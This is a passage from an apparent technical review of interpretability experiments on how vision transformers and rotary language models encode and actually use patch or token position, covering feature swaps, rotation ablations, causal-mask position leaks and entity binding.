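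*DropPos* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2023) treats insensitivity to order as a weakness to correct. The method hides three quarters of the patches and removes the position embeddings from three quarters of the rest. The model learns to predict the removed positions from the visible content and the few positions that remain. After further training on labels, it reached 84.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 83.6% for a well-known method that reconstructs hidden patches.

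To test whether classification needs position, Wang and colleagues hid three quarters of the position embeddings and trained linear probes to predict position. Training on labels raised the probes' accuracy in all three models they compared, for example from 77.3% to 88.0% in their own. They conclude that classification needs a strong grasp of spatial relationships. Since most embeddings were hidden, the probes measured more than whether an added vector survived. But the probes still measured what can be decoded, and classification training could make position easier to predict without the classifier using it.

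In *Masked Jigsaw Puzzle*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022) wanted to protect privacy by making models less sensitive to patch order. Position embeddings can help an attacker reconstruct a training image from the gradients it produces. During training, the researchers shuffled some patches and gave them all the same "unknown" position embedding.

Their measurements are hard to reconcile with the original claim. When about a quarter of the patches moved (a shuffle ratio of 0.27), accuracy fell from 79.8% to 36.0% in a small DeiT model and from 78.1% to 18.7% in a small standard vision transformer. A DeiT model trained without position embeddings scored 77.5%, and shuffling changed none of its predictions. The architecture is thus insensitive to order without position encodings, but a model trained with them can lose that insensitivity almost entirely.

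### What the size of a drop can show

A small drop in performance after shuffling shows that the model can do that task, on those images, without the normal pairing of patches and embeddings. It doesn't show that the model lacks position information or would ignore it on another task. The pieces may have been large enough to contain whole objects, or most labels may depend on colour and texture.

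The model may also have inferred the original layout from the patches' content, as Zhai and colleagues' models learned to do. It would then still use spatial relationships, but not those given by the embeddings. A probe trained to predict each patch's original position, with a new permutation for every image, could show whether that layout can be decoded from the activations. Showing that the model uses it would require a further intervention.

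If permuting the embeddings causes a large drop in performance, the output depends on which embedding goes with which patch. But some of the drop may come from unusual combinations of embedding and content. Zeroing the embeddings helps separate the effect of removing the position signal from the effect of supplying a wrong one. In the SAM model that Mannes and colleagues tested, permuting the embeddings did more damage than zeroing them.

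A random permutation also destroys rows, columns, neighbourhoods and absolute positions at once, so we can't tell from a large drop in performance which of them the model uses. More orderly permutations could help separate them. Reversing the order of the columns keeps neighbours together but swaps left and right. Moving every embedding one column over, with the last column wrapping round to the first, keeps nearly all the offsets but changes every absolute position. If a model still performs well after these changes but fails under a random permutation, it probably depends more on which patches are close together than on exactly where they are.

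## Vision transformers with added embeddings: do they use patch position?

Permuting the embeddings scrambles a vision transformer's position signal before any layer has processed it. To test whether deeper layers use position, an experimenter has to edit the signal after earlier layers have mixed it with image content. Mannes and colleagues ran the most direct test of this kind, editing position at the input to the third of twelve layers in the supervised, AugReg, DINO and SAM models. SAM here means sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method, not the Segment Anything segmentation model. The DINO model has no classifier, so the accuracy results come from the other three.

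### Finding row and column features

Mannes and colleagues found the position features with a sparse autoencoder that rebuilds each activation from only the $k$ strongest features in its dictionary. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), which applied the same kind of autoencoder to other models, gives the equations for an activation $h$:

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b)\big),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b .$$

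The encoder matrix gives every feature a score, and TopK sets all but the $k$ highest scores to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one feature contributes to the reconstruction $\hat h$. Training minimizes the error $h-\hat h$. Mannes and colleagues trained one autoencoder per model on 20,000 photographs, with 3,840 features and $k=64$. The error still accounted for 11–14% of the variance in activations from held-out images.

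They chose the position features in three steps:

1. For each of the 196 places on the grid, they listed the features whose average activation there most exceeded their average elsewhere.
2. They scored each listed feature for rows and for columns. The row score is the feature's average activation in its most active row, divided by its average over the whole grid.
3. For each place, they kept the feature with the best row score and the feature with the best column score.

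A feature that is equally active everywhere scores 1. One that is active only in a single row scores 14, and one that covers two rows equally scores 7. The chosen features had average scores between 5.2 and 9.8 in the four models, as we would expect from bands one to three rows or columns wide. Many places shared a feature, so the procedure kept only 20 features in the supervised model, 18 in DINO, 20 in AugReg and 24 in SAM. In the supervised model, nine of the ten row features each covered one or two adjacent rows, and together they covered the grid in order. Nine of the ten column features did the same for columns.

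None of these steps used the model's output, which matters because Makelov and colleagues showed that searching for whatever changes the output most can find misleading directions. A feature could still have passed the selection by responding to sky, which is usually at the top of a photograph, but in the examples that Mannes and colleagues plotted, shuffling an image's patches left the active bands where they were. Two of those examples were less clear, as SAM's row feature had a second band near the bottom of the image and DINO's column feature was weak and diffuse.

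*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* independently found features for particular rows, columns and patches in a supervised vision transformer. Together, these features covered the whole grid, and they became more diffuse in deeper layers.

### Removing the features

Zeroing the 20 position features in the supervised model lowered the accuracy of an exact-position probe from nearly 100% to 22.9%, while zeroing 20 random features left it at 99.1%. With the position features zeroed, probe accuracy was 4.3% in DINO, 29.3% in AugReg and 11.3% in SAM, compared with 0.5% for guessing. The probes were trained on the edited activations, so the drops do not come from testing a probe trained on the original activations on unfamiliar data.

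As Mannes and colleagues removed features from the supervised model, probe accuracy fell sooner than grid structure did. Accuracy was 95.9% with four features removed and 60.5% with eight. SSDC, the correlation between patches' similarity and their closeness, dropped little until only a few features remained. A probe cannot recover exact positions once some bands are missing, but SSDC only requires nearby patches to be more alike than distant ones.

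The row and column features are largely separate. The researchers fitted regressions to predict each patch's row and column, where an $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction. In the supervised model, removing the row features lowered the $R^2$ for rows from 0.99 to 0.52, and removing the column features lowered the $R^2$ for columns from 0.99 to 0.71. In all four models, removing the features for one axis left the $R^2$ for the other at 0.92 or above. The features therefore work much like a pair of coordinates, but they do not hold all the information about either axis, since the regressions could still partly predict row and column after the features were removed.

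Later layers did not restore the position information that the edit removed, as the probe's accuracy rose by no more than 1.5 points at any later layer in any of the four models. This makes sense because these models receive position only at the input, whereas rotary models apply it again in every layer and can partly rebuild it.

### Swapping the features between patches

Removing the features shows that they carry position, but swapping their values is a better test of whether the classifier uses position. The same-patch swap takes values from the same place in another photograph, and the other-patch swap takes them from a different place in the same photograph. In both swaps, the researchers added back the autoencoder's error so that only the chosen features changed.

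The table shows the percentage of photographs that each model labelled correctly.

| Edit to the features | Supervised | AugReg | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | 78.6 | 81.0 |
| Same-patch swap | 80.8 | 77.9 | 80.7 |
| Other-patch swap | 56.0 | 53.7 | 49.3 |
| Position features set to zero | 61.5 | 56.6 | 65.2 |
| Position features set to their mean | 62.8 | 59.8 | 65.1 |
| Matched random features set to zero | 76.6 | 75.3 | 79.1 |

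The same-patch swap lowers performance by at most 0.7 points. The other-patch swap lowers it by 24.8 points more than the same-patch swap in the supervised model, 24.2 more in AugReg and 31.4 more in SAM. The standard error of this difference is 0.7 points for the supervised model and 1.5 for SAM. Mannes and colleagues did not keep AugReg's results for individual images, so it has no standard error, but a gap of 24 points on 1,000 images is far too large to be due to chance.

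Both swaps keep the features present and combine parts of two activations, so neither property can explain the gap between them. If the features also carried image content, the same-patch swap should do more harm, because it brings in values from an unrelated image. The remaining difference is that the other-patch swap gives each patch the wrong position, so the classifier must depend on the position these features encode.

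AugReg, like the other two models, does worse with wrong positions than with none. Setting the features to their mean has nearly the same effect as zeroing them, so little of the loss from zeroing comes from removing their average contribution, which was a possible problem in some of the language model experiments.

Zeroing random features matched on activity lowered accuracy by only 1.9 to 4.6 points, which is 13.9 to 18.7 points less than zeroing the position features. It also left SSDC and the position probe's results almost unchanged. So zeroing active features does some harm in itself, but far too little to explain the effect of zeroing the position features.

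The other-patch swap does not fully replace the old position. After the swap, a probe can still find a patch's true position 61.3% of the time in the supervised model, 90.0% in AugReg and 50.2% in SAM. Later layers therefore receive two conflicting positions, and some of the lost accuracy may come from the conflict. But the conflict could lower accuracy only if those layers used the edited features, so the swap is still good evidence that the models use patch position.

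The other-patch swap lowers accuracy about half as much as permuting the embeddings before the first layer does. In the supervised model, for example, the swap lowers accuracy by 25.1 points and the permutation by 52.7. Some of the difference probably arises because the first two layers have already used the correct embeddings before the swap. Some may come from position information outside the chosen features.

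### What remains decodable

After removing the features, Mannes and colleagues found that much of the remaining position information was in the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Adding this error back made position much easier to decode but restored little of the grid structure.

| Model | Exact-position probe after removal | SSDC: intact | SSDC: after removal | Loss of label accuracy |
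|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 67.2% | 0.76 | 0.25 | 19.6 points |
| DINO | 84.4% | 0.47 | 0.07 | no classifier |
| AugReg | 93.2% | 0.75 | 0.09 | 22.0 points |
| SAM | 57.0% | 0.55 | 0.23 | 15.8 points |

Of the three classifiers, AugReg keeps the most decodable position and loses the most accuracy, while SAM keeps the least and loses the least. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but how much position a probe can recover clearly does not predict how well a model performs without the features.

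The evidence does not establish that the classifiers ignore the leftover position. The supervised model still labels 61.5% of photographs correctly without its position features, compared with 24.9% when its position embeddings are zero from the start. The leftover position might explain part of this difference, and so might the computation in the first two layers.

Another swap could help separate these explanations. An experimenter could average the error at each patch position over many shuffled images, then swap only those averages between positions. Swapping whole errors would scramble the picture, because the error also contains image content. If accuracy hardly changed after the averages were swapped, the leftover position information would be decodable but mostly unused.

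Some position information probably lies outside the features. If each feature were either on or off and the bands did not overlap, nine row bands and nine column bands would divide the image into 81 cells. A probe given only the cell could correctly locate at most one patch per cell, or 81 of the 196 patches (41%). A perfect probe needs finer information, either from how strongly the features fire or from the rest of the activation.

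### Position through the depth of the network

The four models differ greatly in how many layers exact position stays decodable for. The table gives the accuracy of a linear probe at the input to several layers, again with shuffled patches so that the probe cannot use image content. The last two rows give the accuracy after the models' position features are removed at layer 3, without the error added back.

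| Model | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 100.0% | 100.0% | 95.1% | 71.3% | 32.1% | 8.1% |
| AugReg | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 93.5% | 76.5% | 35.3% |
| DINO | 69.2% | 96.6% | 90.1% | 84.4% | 75.7% | 68.8% |
| SAM | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.6% | 96.1% | 91.3% |
| Supervised, features removed | 100.0% | 21.5% | 18.5% | 14.4% | 7.3% | 3.2% |
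| SAM, features removed | 99.9% | 11.3% | 12.8% | 12.5% | 12.3% | 11.7% |

The decoding scores of the supervised model and SAM differ most at the last layer, yet the other-patch swap at the third layer seriously damages both models. The supervised model evidently uses position somewhere after the swap, even though most of the exact position can no longer be decoded at the last layer. SAM's high score shows that position can still be decoded at the last layer, but not that the last layer uses it.

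The decline in the supervised model also does not show where the model uses position. Later updates may obscure the position signal, or a layer may combine a patch's position with its content into something more useful, such as which side of an object the patch is on. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes a feature that responds to the left side of objects and traces part of its input to position features in earlier layers. The paper estimates these connections from gradients, which only approximate the effect of an intervention. If this kind of conversion is common, position could affect the label long after a probe stops being able to recover the patch's exact coordinates.

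In DINO, exact position is easier to decode at the third layer than at the input, which suggests that the first two layers strengthen the positional signal relative to the image content. This increase is somewhat better evidence that the signal serves a purpose than if it merely persisted, but it is not evidence about any particular behaviour.

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) also found that training affects how much positional information remains in the middle layers. It probed a supervised model and DINOv2. In both, position was almost perfectly decodable in the early layers and about 20% decodable in the deepest, but DINOv2 kept more of it in between. The researchers also averaged the activations at each position over 5,000 photographs. DINOv2's averages kept the shape of a two-dimensional sheet throughout the network, while the supervised model's had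 collapsed almost to a line by layer 5. These shapes may not reflect position alone, because averages over ordinary photographs include typical content, such as sky at the top.

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* also split attention scores into position and content parts. Content–content interactions were the largest, followed by content–position interactions. Shi and colleagues calculated that the position–position term dominates, but the two results do not necessarily conflict. Shi and colleagues calculated expected scores, in which positive and negative values can cancel, while the decomposition paper measured squared sizes, which cannot cancel. If attention mostly uses position together with content, that would help explain why giving a patch the wrong position does damage. However, the size of a term in the attention score does not show how much it affects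 the label.

To find more precisely where the model uses position, researchers could repeat both swaps at the input to each later layer. The gap between their effects should shrink once the remaining layers no longer use the features. Each layer would need its own autoencoder, because the features that encode position may differ between layers.

### Evidence beyond ImageNet labels

Mannes and colleagues edited the features of added-embedding models at only one layer, which they chose by looking at the supervised model. At that layer, the supervised model had 93% of its peak grid structure, but the other three had only 54–90%. All four models are base size with 224-pixel images, and they were tested only on ImageNet classification. The paper dates from October 2026, and no other group appears to have repeated its swaps. The agreement between three classifiers with different training is reassuring,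 but it doesn't show how strongly larger models use position or what happens on other tasks.

Object detection would allow a more precise test. If a detector uses the position features to place its boxes, moving an object's features three columns to the right should move the predicted box by the same amount. Correctly predicting where the box moves would meet the definition of use more fully than observing a drop in accuracy. Segmentation and counting would also be more useful tests than ImageNet classification, since many ImageNet photographs can be labelled from texture alone.

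The closest evidence on detection comes from *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026). It studied models in which a vision transformer turns an image into tokens and a language model answers questions about the image. The researchers shuffled all the image tokens at the input to the language model, then asked the model either to list the objects in the image or to give the coordinates of a box around one of them. The table gives the scores as percentages.

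| Model | Boxes: intact | Boxes: shuffled | Objects: intact | Objects: shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 35.3 | 1.9 | 58.1 | 62.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 47.0 | 0.3 | 65.3 | 67.0 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 72.6 | 4.7 | 83.3 | 81.2 |

Shuffling the tokens almost eliminates correct boxes but barely affects object naming, which even improves in the LLaVA models. How much a model depends on token order therefore varies greatly with the task. This is consistent with the large effect of position on ImageNet labels, because Schaumlöffel and colleagues shuffled the tokens after the vision transformer had processed the intact image using the correct positions. Their experiment tests how the language model uses token order, not how the vision transformer uses its embeddings.

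Tests that compare activations directly have different limitations. In the stereo-matching experiment by Shi and colleagues, zeroing the embeddings of Segment Anything raised its average error from 19.7 to 47.1 pixels. Its recall by the stricter of two criteria hardly changed, from 0.153 to 0.156, so most of the extra error probably came from points that the intact model already matched badly. The experiment also measured how well the model's activations match between two views, rather than how well it segments images.

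Positional information can interfere with matching activations between images. *INSID3* (Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues, 2026) segments objects by comparing DINOv3 activations in a new image with those in a labelled example. Patches at the same place in unrelated images tended to match regardless of what they showed. The researchers estimated a position subspace from an image of random noise and projected it out, which improved matching between images. They kept the original activations for grouping patches within an image, where spatial information helps. *What DINO saw* (Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues, 2026) also links positional bias to poor segmentation of unfamiliar kinds of image.

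Cuttano and colleagues found the bias much weaker in DINOv2, which has added embeddings, than in DINOv3, which is a rotary model. But in both kinds of model, cosine similarity compares activations along every direction, including directions that no later layer reads. Position can therefore affect a segmentation method built on these activations even if the vision transformer itself doesn't use it.

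Models trained without position embeddings can also do well on tasks that require layout. In *Active Spatial Guidance*, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) trained vision transformers with no position signal but with an extra objective of predicting each patch's row and column from its final activation. These models did better than matched models with learned embeddings or rotary encodings on classification, segmentation and depth estimation. *Locality-Attending Vision Transformer* (2026) reports that a model with its modified attention and no position embeddings also beat a standard vision transformer that had them.

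The models that Liu and colleagues trained must infer position from the patches' content, but their success does not show that a network trained with position embeddings ignores those embeddings. The supervised, AugReg and SAM models had the same pixels available during the swaps and still lost about a third of their accuracy when their position features were wrong.

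## Rotary models: position as an operation, not a stored vector

Swapping position features between patches works in a model with added position embeddings because earlier layers carry the position signal forward in each patch's vector. A rotary model adds no position vector, and its rotations affect the residual stream only by changing how much each token attends to the others. A probe on the residual stream therefore detects position only through its effects on attention's output, and can miss the signal that attention uses.

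Mannes and colleagues tried their sparse autoencoder on two rotary models. In one, passing the activations through the autoencoder without editing them raised SSDC by up to 0.214. The most selective features scored at most 3.4 for rows or columns, compared with averages of 5.2 to 9.8 in the models with added embeddings. The researchers therefore edited the rotations instead.

### Editing a rotation

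Rotations affect an attention score only through the offset between two tokens, so adding the same number to every position leaves the scores unchanged. This kind of shift harmed language models with learned embeddings, but it can't harm a purely rotary model, apart from rounding errors. Shifting only some tokens does change offsets, so experimenters can use this to move one item relative to the rest.

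Setting a plane's rotation to the identity makes its score equal to $q_1k_1+q_2k_2$ for every pair of tokens. An intact plane gives this score when a token attends to itself, so the edit in effect puts every token at the same position. The edit might do harm simply because this is an unusual input for a head.

Shuffling the rotations, so that each patch gets another patch's rotation, is a good control for this. The offsets all occur in ordinary images, but they belong to the wrong pairs of patches. The table shows the percentage of ImageNet photographs that each of three rotary classifiers labelled correctly. One classifier has a register token, an extra token that represents no part of the image.

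| Model | Intact | Off in first six layers | Off in all layers | Shuffled in all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 84.6 | 70.5 | 38.8 | 33.8 |
| Base with register | 83.9 | 56.3 | 29.5 | 22.7 |
| Small | 81.3 | 48.7 | 24.0 | 20.8 |

Wrong rotations hurt 3 to 7 points more than no rotations, so unfamiliar offsets can't be the main reason for the loss. These classifiers use the offsets between patches.

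An experimenter can also choose planes by how fast they turn. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) describes experiments that freeze only the fast rotations in Qwen and Llama language models. Where the fast planes are stored depends on how the model pairs its dimensions. The four models in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) pair each dimension with another that is half a head's width away, so the first block of stored dimensions does not contain the fastest planes.

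### Rows, columns and the edge of the image

Mannes and colleagues turned off either the row planes or the column planes in every layer, then trained probes on the input to the fifth layer. Random guessing would be 7.1% accurate.

| Model | Row probe: intact | Rows off | Columns off | Column probe: intact | Rows off | Columns off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 65.5% | 7.8% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 63.4% | 7.8% |
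| Base with register | 69.7% | 7.8% | 74.2% | 69.2% | 69.8% | 7.6% |
| DINOv3 | 75.4% | 8.2% | 81.7% | 77.2% | 70.3% | 8.3% |
| Small | 36.0% | 7.8% | 31.0% | 50.2% | 49.7% | 7.9% |

Turning off one axis removes nearly everything a probe can decode about it. The other axis loses at most 7 points and in several cases becomes easier to decode. The separation is cleaner than in the models with added embeddings, where removing row or column features left part of each coordinate in place.

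Turning off 16 random planes in the base model left the row probe at 40.5% and the column probe at 42.0%. It also lowered SSDC to 0.050, compared with 0.159 without row rotations and 0.234 without column rotations. SSDC can therefore fall further even when more row and column information remains. This control used one random draw and matched the number of planes but not their speeds.

Rotations supply only offsets, yet the probes can find a patch's absolute row. The edges of the image may explain how. A patch in the top row has nothing above it, so a head that normally attends upwards must put its attention elsewhere. This makes edge patches recognisable, and later layers can pass the information inwards, with some loss. This explanation fits the earlier finding that the probes do far better at the edge of the image than in the middle.

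The class and register tokens, which receive no rotation, are another possible reference point. When Mannes and colleagues stopped patches from attending to them, probes still found the row or column of edge patches 72–91% of the time. The border therefore seems to be the main source of absolute position. The extra tokens matter too, especially in DINOv3, where SSDC at the fifth layer fell from 0.95 to 0.19 without them.

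### Later layers rebuild position

Mannes and colleagues tested how much positional information later layers can rebuild by turning off all the rotations in the first six layers, leaving them on in the rest, and measuring SSDC at the input to the last layer. On a scale where 0 means no rotations anywhere and 1 means the intact model, the four models scored between 0.50 and 0.71. With rotations off in the first nine layers, the base model and DINOv3 scored only 0.28 and 0.24.

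The models depend on rotations in different layers. With rotations in only the first six layers, the base model scores 0.48 on this scale and DINOv3 scores 0.85. With rotations in only the last six, the base model scores 0.71 and DINOv3 scores 0.50.

To find which heads do the rebuilding, the researchers kept one head's rotations off while the rest recovered. Most of the important heads restore mainly one axis. In the base model, keeping the top head's rotations off lowers row recovery by 5.2 points and column recovery by 0.1 points. The top head in the small model has no clear effect on either axis. A "head" here means the same head number in each of the last six layers, which have separate weights, so the experiment doesn't identify a single component.

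The top rebuilding head is the one described earlier, whose removal lowers accuracy by 4.3 to 7.6 points after the first six layers have run without rotations, but by only 0.4 to 1.2 points in the intact models. Without those rotations, removing it lowers accuracy more than removing any other head in all three classifiers. The researchers chose the head by its effect on SSDC, and a choice unrelated to accuracy would pick the head with the largest effect on accuracy in all three models only once in 864 times.

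In each intact model, at least one other head hurts performance more when removed than the top rebuilder does. An experimenter who tested heads one at a time in these models would have had no reason to single out the top rebuilder.

Such tests can badly understate how much a model uses its rotations, as results from the base model show. Turning off the rotations in each of its 12 heads separately in the last six layers lowers performance by 4.3 points in total, and turning them off in the first six layers lowers it by 14.1. These losses add up to 18.4 points, but turning off all the same rotations together lowers performance by 45.8. The additional 27.4 points are lost only when the early and late layers can't compensate for each other, or when several heads are disabled at once.

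### One model with both encodings

The hybrid model, which uses both added position embeddings and rotations, shows the sharpest contrast between what can be decoded and what the model uses. Mannes and colleagues removed each signal in turn and probed for exact position at the input to the fifth layer.

| Signals present | Exact-position probe |
|---|---|
| Embeddings and rotations | 85.1% |
| Embeddings only | 88.6% |
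| Rotations only | 4.1% |
| Neither | 0.8% |

Removing the rotations makes position slightly easier to decode but cuts the model's accuracy by more than half. The probe relies almost entirely on the embeddings, but the classifier also needs the rotations. Position information in the embeddings does not help a head that normally receives the offset between two patches through a rotation, unless its trained weights can compute the offset from it.

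The contrast depends partly on which layer is probed. With rotations off, SSDC stays close to normal up to the seventh layer, then falls to 0.09 at the last, compared with 0.43 in the intact model. With embeddings removed, SSDC starts near zero and climbs to 0.42. A probe near the end of the network might therefore have detected a problem. Shuffling the hybrid's rotations would show how much of the accuracy loss comes from giving every pair of patches the same offset.

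### Fast and slow rotations in language models

The planes in a rotary language model turn at very different speeds. In Gemma 7B, each head has 128 planes, and the fastest turns by 1 radian (57 degrees) per token, about 10,000 times as fast as the slowest. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, measured the length of the queries and keys in each plane, which limits how much that plane can affect the score. On average, the queries and keys were much longer in the slow planes. The exceptions were heads that attend to the current or previous token regardless of the words. These heads rely mostly on the fastest planes.

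Fast planes can pick out the previous token more easily than GPT-2's slow helix because they rotate more between adjacent tokens. If every token has the same key and the query lines up with the key one place back, the score follows a cosine with a peak of $S$, as it does on the helix. The fastest plane turns by 1 radian per token, compared with about 0.006 on the helix, so the previous token scores $0.46\,S$ higher than its neighbours. A score gap of 3 requires $S\approx 6.5$, compared with about 160,000 on the one-turn helix.

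A single fast plane would also pick out the wrong tokens, because it returns to nearly the same angle 44 tokens further back, after seven full turns. Gemma's next plane turns by 0.93 radians per token, so at that distance it points almost the opposite way, with a cosine of −0.99. A head that combines several fast planes can therefore single out one offset. Barbero and colleagues prove that this works at any chosen precision for texts up to a fixed length. A head without a positional encoding can't single out an offset for every input, because repeated tokens can have identical keys.

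The slow planes turn so little between nearby tokens that a head can use them to compare content almost regardless of distance. To test this, Barbero and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models with the slowest quarter of the rotations removed. On Wikipedia text, perplexity was 4.441, compared with 4.463 for ordinary rotary encoding and 4.859 for no encoding. On a second dataset, the reduced and ordinary rotary models were practically equal. A model trained without the slowest rotations evidently doesn't need them, but this doesn't show what an already trained Gemma would lose if they were removed.

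Vector length only sets an upper limit on a plane's effect, so it isn't evidence of use either. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) tests use more directly in Pythia-410m, a rotary language model, by removing one component of a previous-token head's attention weights, apparently the part that multiplies the sine of the offset. This flattens the head's peak at the previous token and quadruples the loss on copying repeated text, so copying depends on how this head responds to the offset.

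*Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) examines YaRN, a scaling method that slows the slow rotations further and leaves the fast ones nearly unchanged. In a Qwen model, a head that attends by position kept its average attention pattern under YaRN, while a head that matches content shifted its attention among distant tokens. The division between fast and slow planes predicts this, although these are only one example of each kind of head.

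### How the causal mask reveals absolute position

Text also has a boundary, because the causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Behind RoPE* that the mask can create position-dependent attention scores even in a network with no trained weights, no positional encoding and unrelated input vectors.

In their simplified network, each token attends to itself and earlier tokens, adds the result to its own vector, and rescales that vector to length 1. By their formula, the tenth token's score in the second layer is 0.068 with the first token and 0.106 with the ninth. Before rescaling, the tenth token's dot product with every earlier token is the same on average. But earlier tokens average over fewer vectors, so their own vectors end up longer, and dividing by length lowers their scores more.

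Adding rotary encoding to the simulation produced a pattern that depended partly on offset and partly on absolute position. The dependence on absolute position disappeared without the mask. Kim and colleagues then averaged the scores of Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B over 1,000 texts and subtracted the mean for each offset. The remainder was on a scale of about ±1, compared with about ±10 for the original scores. A score difference of 1 still multiplies one token's attention relative to another's by 2.7. Some of the remainder may come from content, because the texts appear to start at the beginnings of documents, which differ from later passages.

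Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, measured the leak in individual heads. They first predicted each score from its offset alone, with a separate value for every offset. They then added the two absolute positions as predictors and recorded the increase in the share of variance explained. The table gives the average increase.

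| Model | Intact | Causal mask removed | Rotations off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0143 | 0.0051 | 0.0413 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.0153 | 0.0014 | 0.0496 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0182 | 0.0022 | 0.0391 |

On average, absolute position explains less than 2% of the variance in the intact models, though it explains 24% in one Mistral head. This share is largest when the attending token is among the first five, where it averages 25–31%, and it falls below 2% after about 25 tokens. In a smaller Llama model, it was about as large on random tokens as on ordinary text, so typical content at the start of a document can't explain it. The rise with rotations off may partly reflect the measure, because when scores vary less with offset, absolute position accounts for a larger share of their variance.

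Ruscio and colleagues attribute whatever disappears when they remove the mask to the softmax, which divides by a sum over more tokens at later positions. But they say they measured scores before the softmax, and this sum can't affect scores in the same layer. If so, the mask must affect them through what earlier layers write to the residual stream, much as in Kim's account. Removing the mask is also a drastic change, because it lets trained heads attend to later tokens, which they could never do during training.

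The exact split is also unreliable, because the paper gives two results that can't both be right for the same measurements. The averages in the table imply that 12% of Mistral's leak remains without the mask, but in the layer-by-layer analysis about half or more remains throughout the network.

Part of the remaining leak comes from the marker that begins every text in Llama and Mistral. The marker can attend only to itself, so its activation is the same in every text and gives later tokens a fixed reference point. With the mask removed, replacing the marker's embedding with a random token's reduced the remaining leak among the first five positions by 40%.

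The rest was hard to locate. In Llama-3.2-1B, projecting out the direction that best predicts position reduced the leak by only 3%. Turning off the 52 heads that attend most to the first token reduced it by 8%, while turning off 52 random heads reduced it by 17%. Removing one direction is a weak test because it can miss most of a curved position code, but this result gives no reason to think the leak depends on a single position direction.

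### Is the leak used?

Neither study shows that the leak affects a model's predictions. Ruscio and colleagues do not link it to a fully characterised effect on behaviour, and Kim and colleagues say its effect on performance is unclear. The leak changes attention scores as well as being readable by a probe. But the change may fall on tokens that contribute little to the output, or later layers may cancel it.

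To test whether the model uses the leak, an experimenter could estimate the part of each attention score that depends on absolute position, replace it with the part that belongs to another position, and keep the offset part fixed. If predictions changed as they do when the passage moves, the model would be using the leak. This test would be more direct than putting extra text in front of the passage, which moves it away from the start but also gives the model new words to attend to. Shifting every position index can't answer the question, because it leaves both the offsets and the mask unchanged.

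Models whose rotations are removed after training show how much positional information the mask can supply. Gelberg and colleagues trained a language model with half a billion parameters on 14 billion tokens, removed rotary encoding from every layer and trained it on 2 billion more. It predicted text as well as a model that kept its rotations for all 16 billion tokens, and better than one that never had any. SmolLM, an existing model with 360 million parameters, regained over 95% of its performance after its rotary encoding was removed and it was trained on less than 5 billion more tokens, equal to 0.8% of its original training data.

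These results measure how much retraining recovers, so the intact models may still have used their rotations. They suggest that rotations help training reach good weights, which further training can adapt to work without them. Gelberg and colleagues also removed rotary encoding from Llama2-7B and retrained it on 20 billion tokens. The retrained model scored higher on three long-text tasks than the original did with either of two methods for rescaling its rotations.

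After this retraining, the causal mask is the model's only source of word order. However, Gelberg and colleagues prove that the mask cannot distinguish positions if every token in the input is identical. A model without positional encodings then produces the same output at every position, because averaging identical values gives the same result however many there are. A rotary language model can learn to rely on the mask for position, but nobody has yet shown how much it does so while it still has its rotations.

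## Token index or order of mention: which position is used

Position encodings don't directly supply the order in which a text mentions people or places, although a model may need that order to answer a question. Take the text "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome. Where does Bob live?" If each word and full stop is one token, "Bob" first appears at token index 6 and "Rome" at 9. Bob is also the second person mentioned, and Rome the second city. A model could find "Rome" by selecting the token three places after "Bob", the second city, or the city whose activation holds information about Bob.

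If all the test texts follow this template, the second person mentioned is always at token index 6. A probe for token index and a probe for order of mention will then score the same, even though the model could be using order and not token index.

### Sliding two people past each other

*How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) tested whether LLaMA-30B, a rotary language model, uses token index to connect people with places. Each text had the form "Alice lives in the capital city of France", followed by a similar sentence about Bob, and the model had to name the city where one of them lives.

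Because the model is rotary, an experimenter can move "Alice" without editing its activation:

1. Run the model on the two sentences and save the activations.
2. Run the question, whose tokens attend to the saved activations.
3. In every layer, rotate the key at "Alice" as if the name were at a different token index.

Feng and Steinhardt moved the position indices of the two names towards and then past each other. In the Paris and Rome example, "Alice" would go from index 1 to $1+s$ and "Bob" from 6 to $6-s$, so they trade places at $s=5$. At $s=2$, "Alice" has the same index as the word "in", an overlap that no written text could produce. The researchers also moved the token after each name, because it carried some of the same information.

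If the model used token index to tie people to places, fully swapping the two places' token indices should make it give each person the other's city. When Feng and Steinhardt did this, the probability of the right answer barely changed. As they slid the two places past each other, the probabilities changed slightly, as part of a gradual drift.

The paper calls this drift position-dependent bias. Moving a place later in the text raises its probability as the answer, whether the question is about Alice or Bob. If the model had used token index to tie the place to a person, the move would have raised that probability for one question and lowered it for the other. A likely cause is that rotary attention tends to weaken with distance. Subtracting each place's typical score across both questions removes the bias.

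Token index therefore affects the answer a little, but the model doesn't use it to work out who lives where. The experiment changes only how the question's tokens attend to the saved activations, though. The model had already processed the two sentences with normal rotations, and it may have used token indices or offsets then to link each person to a place.

### A tag for each pair

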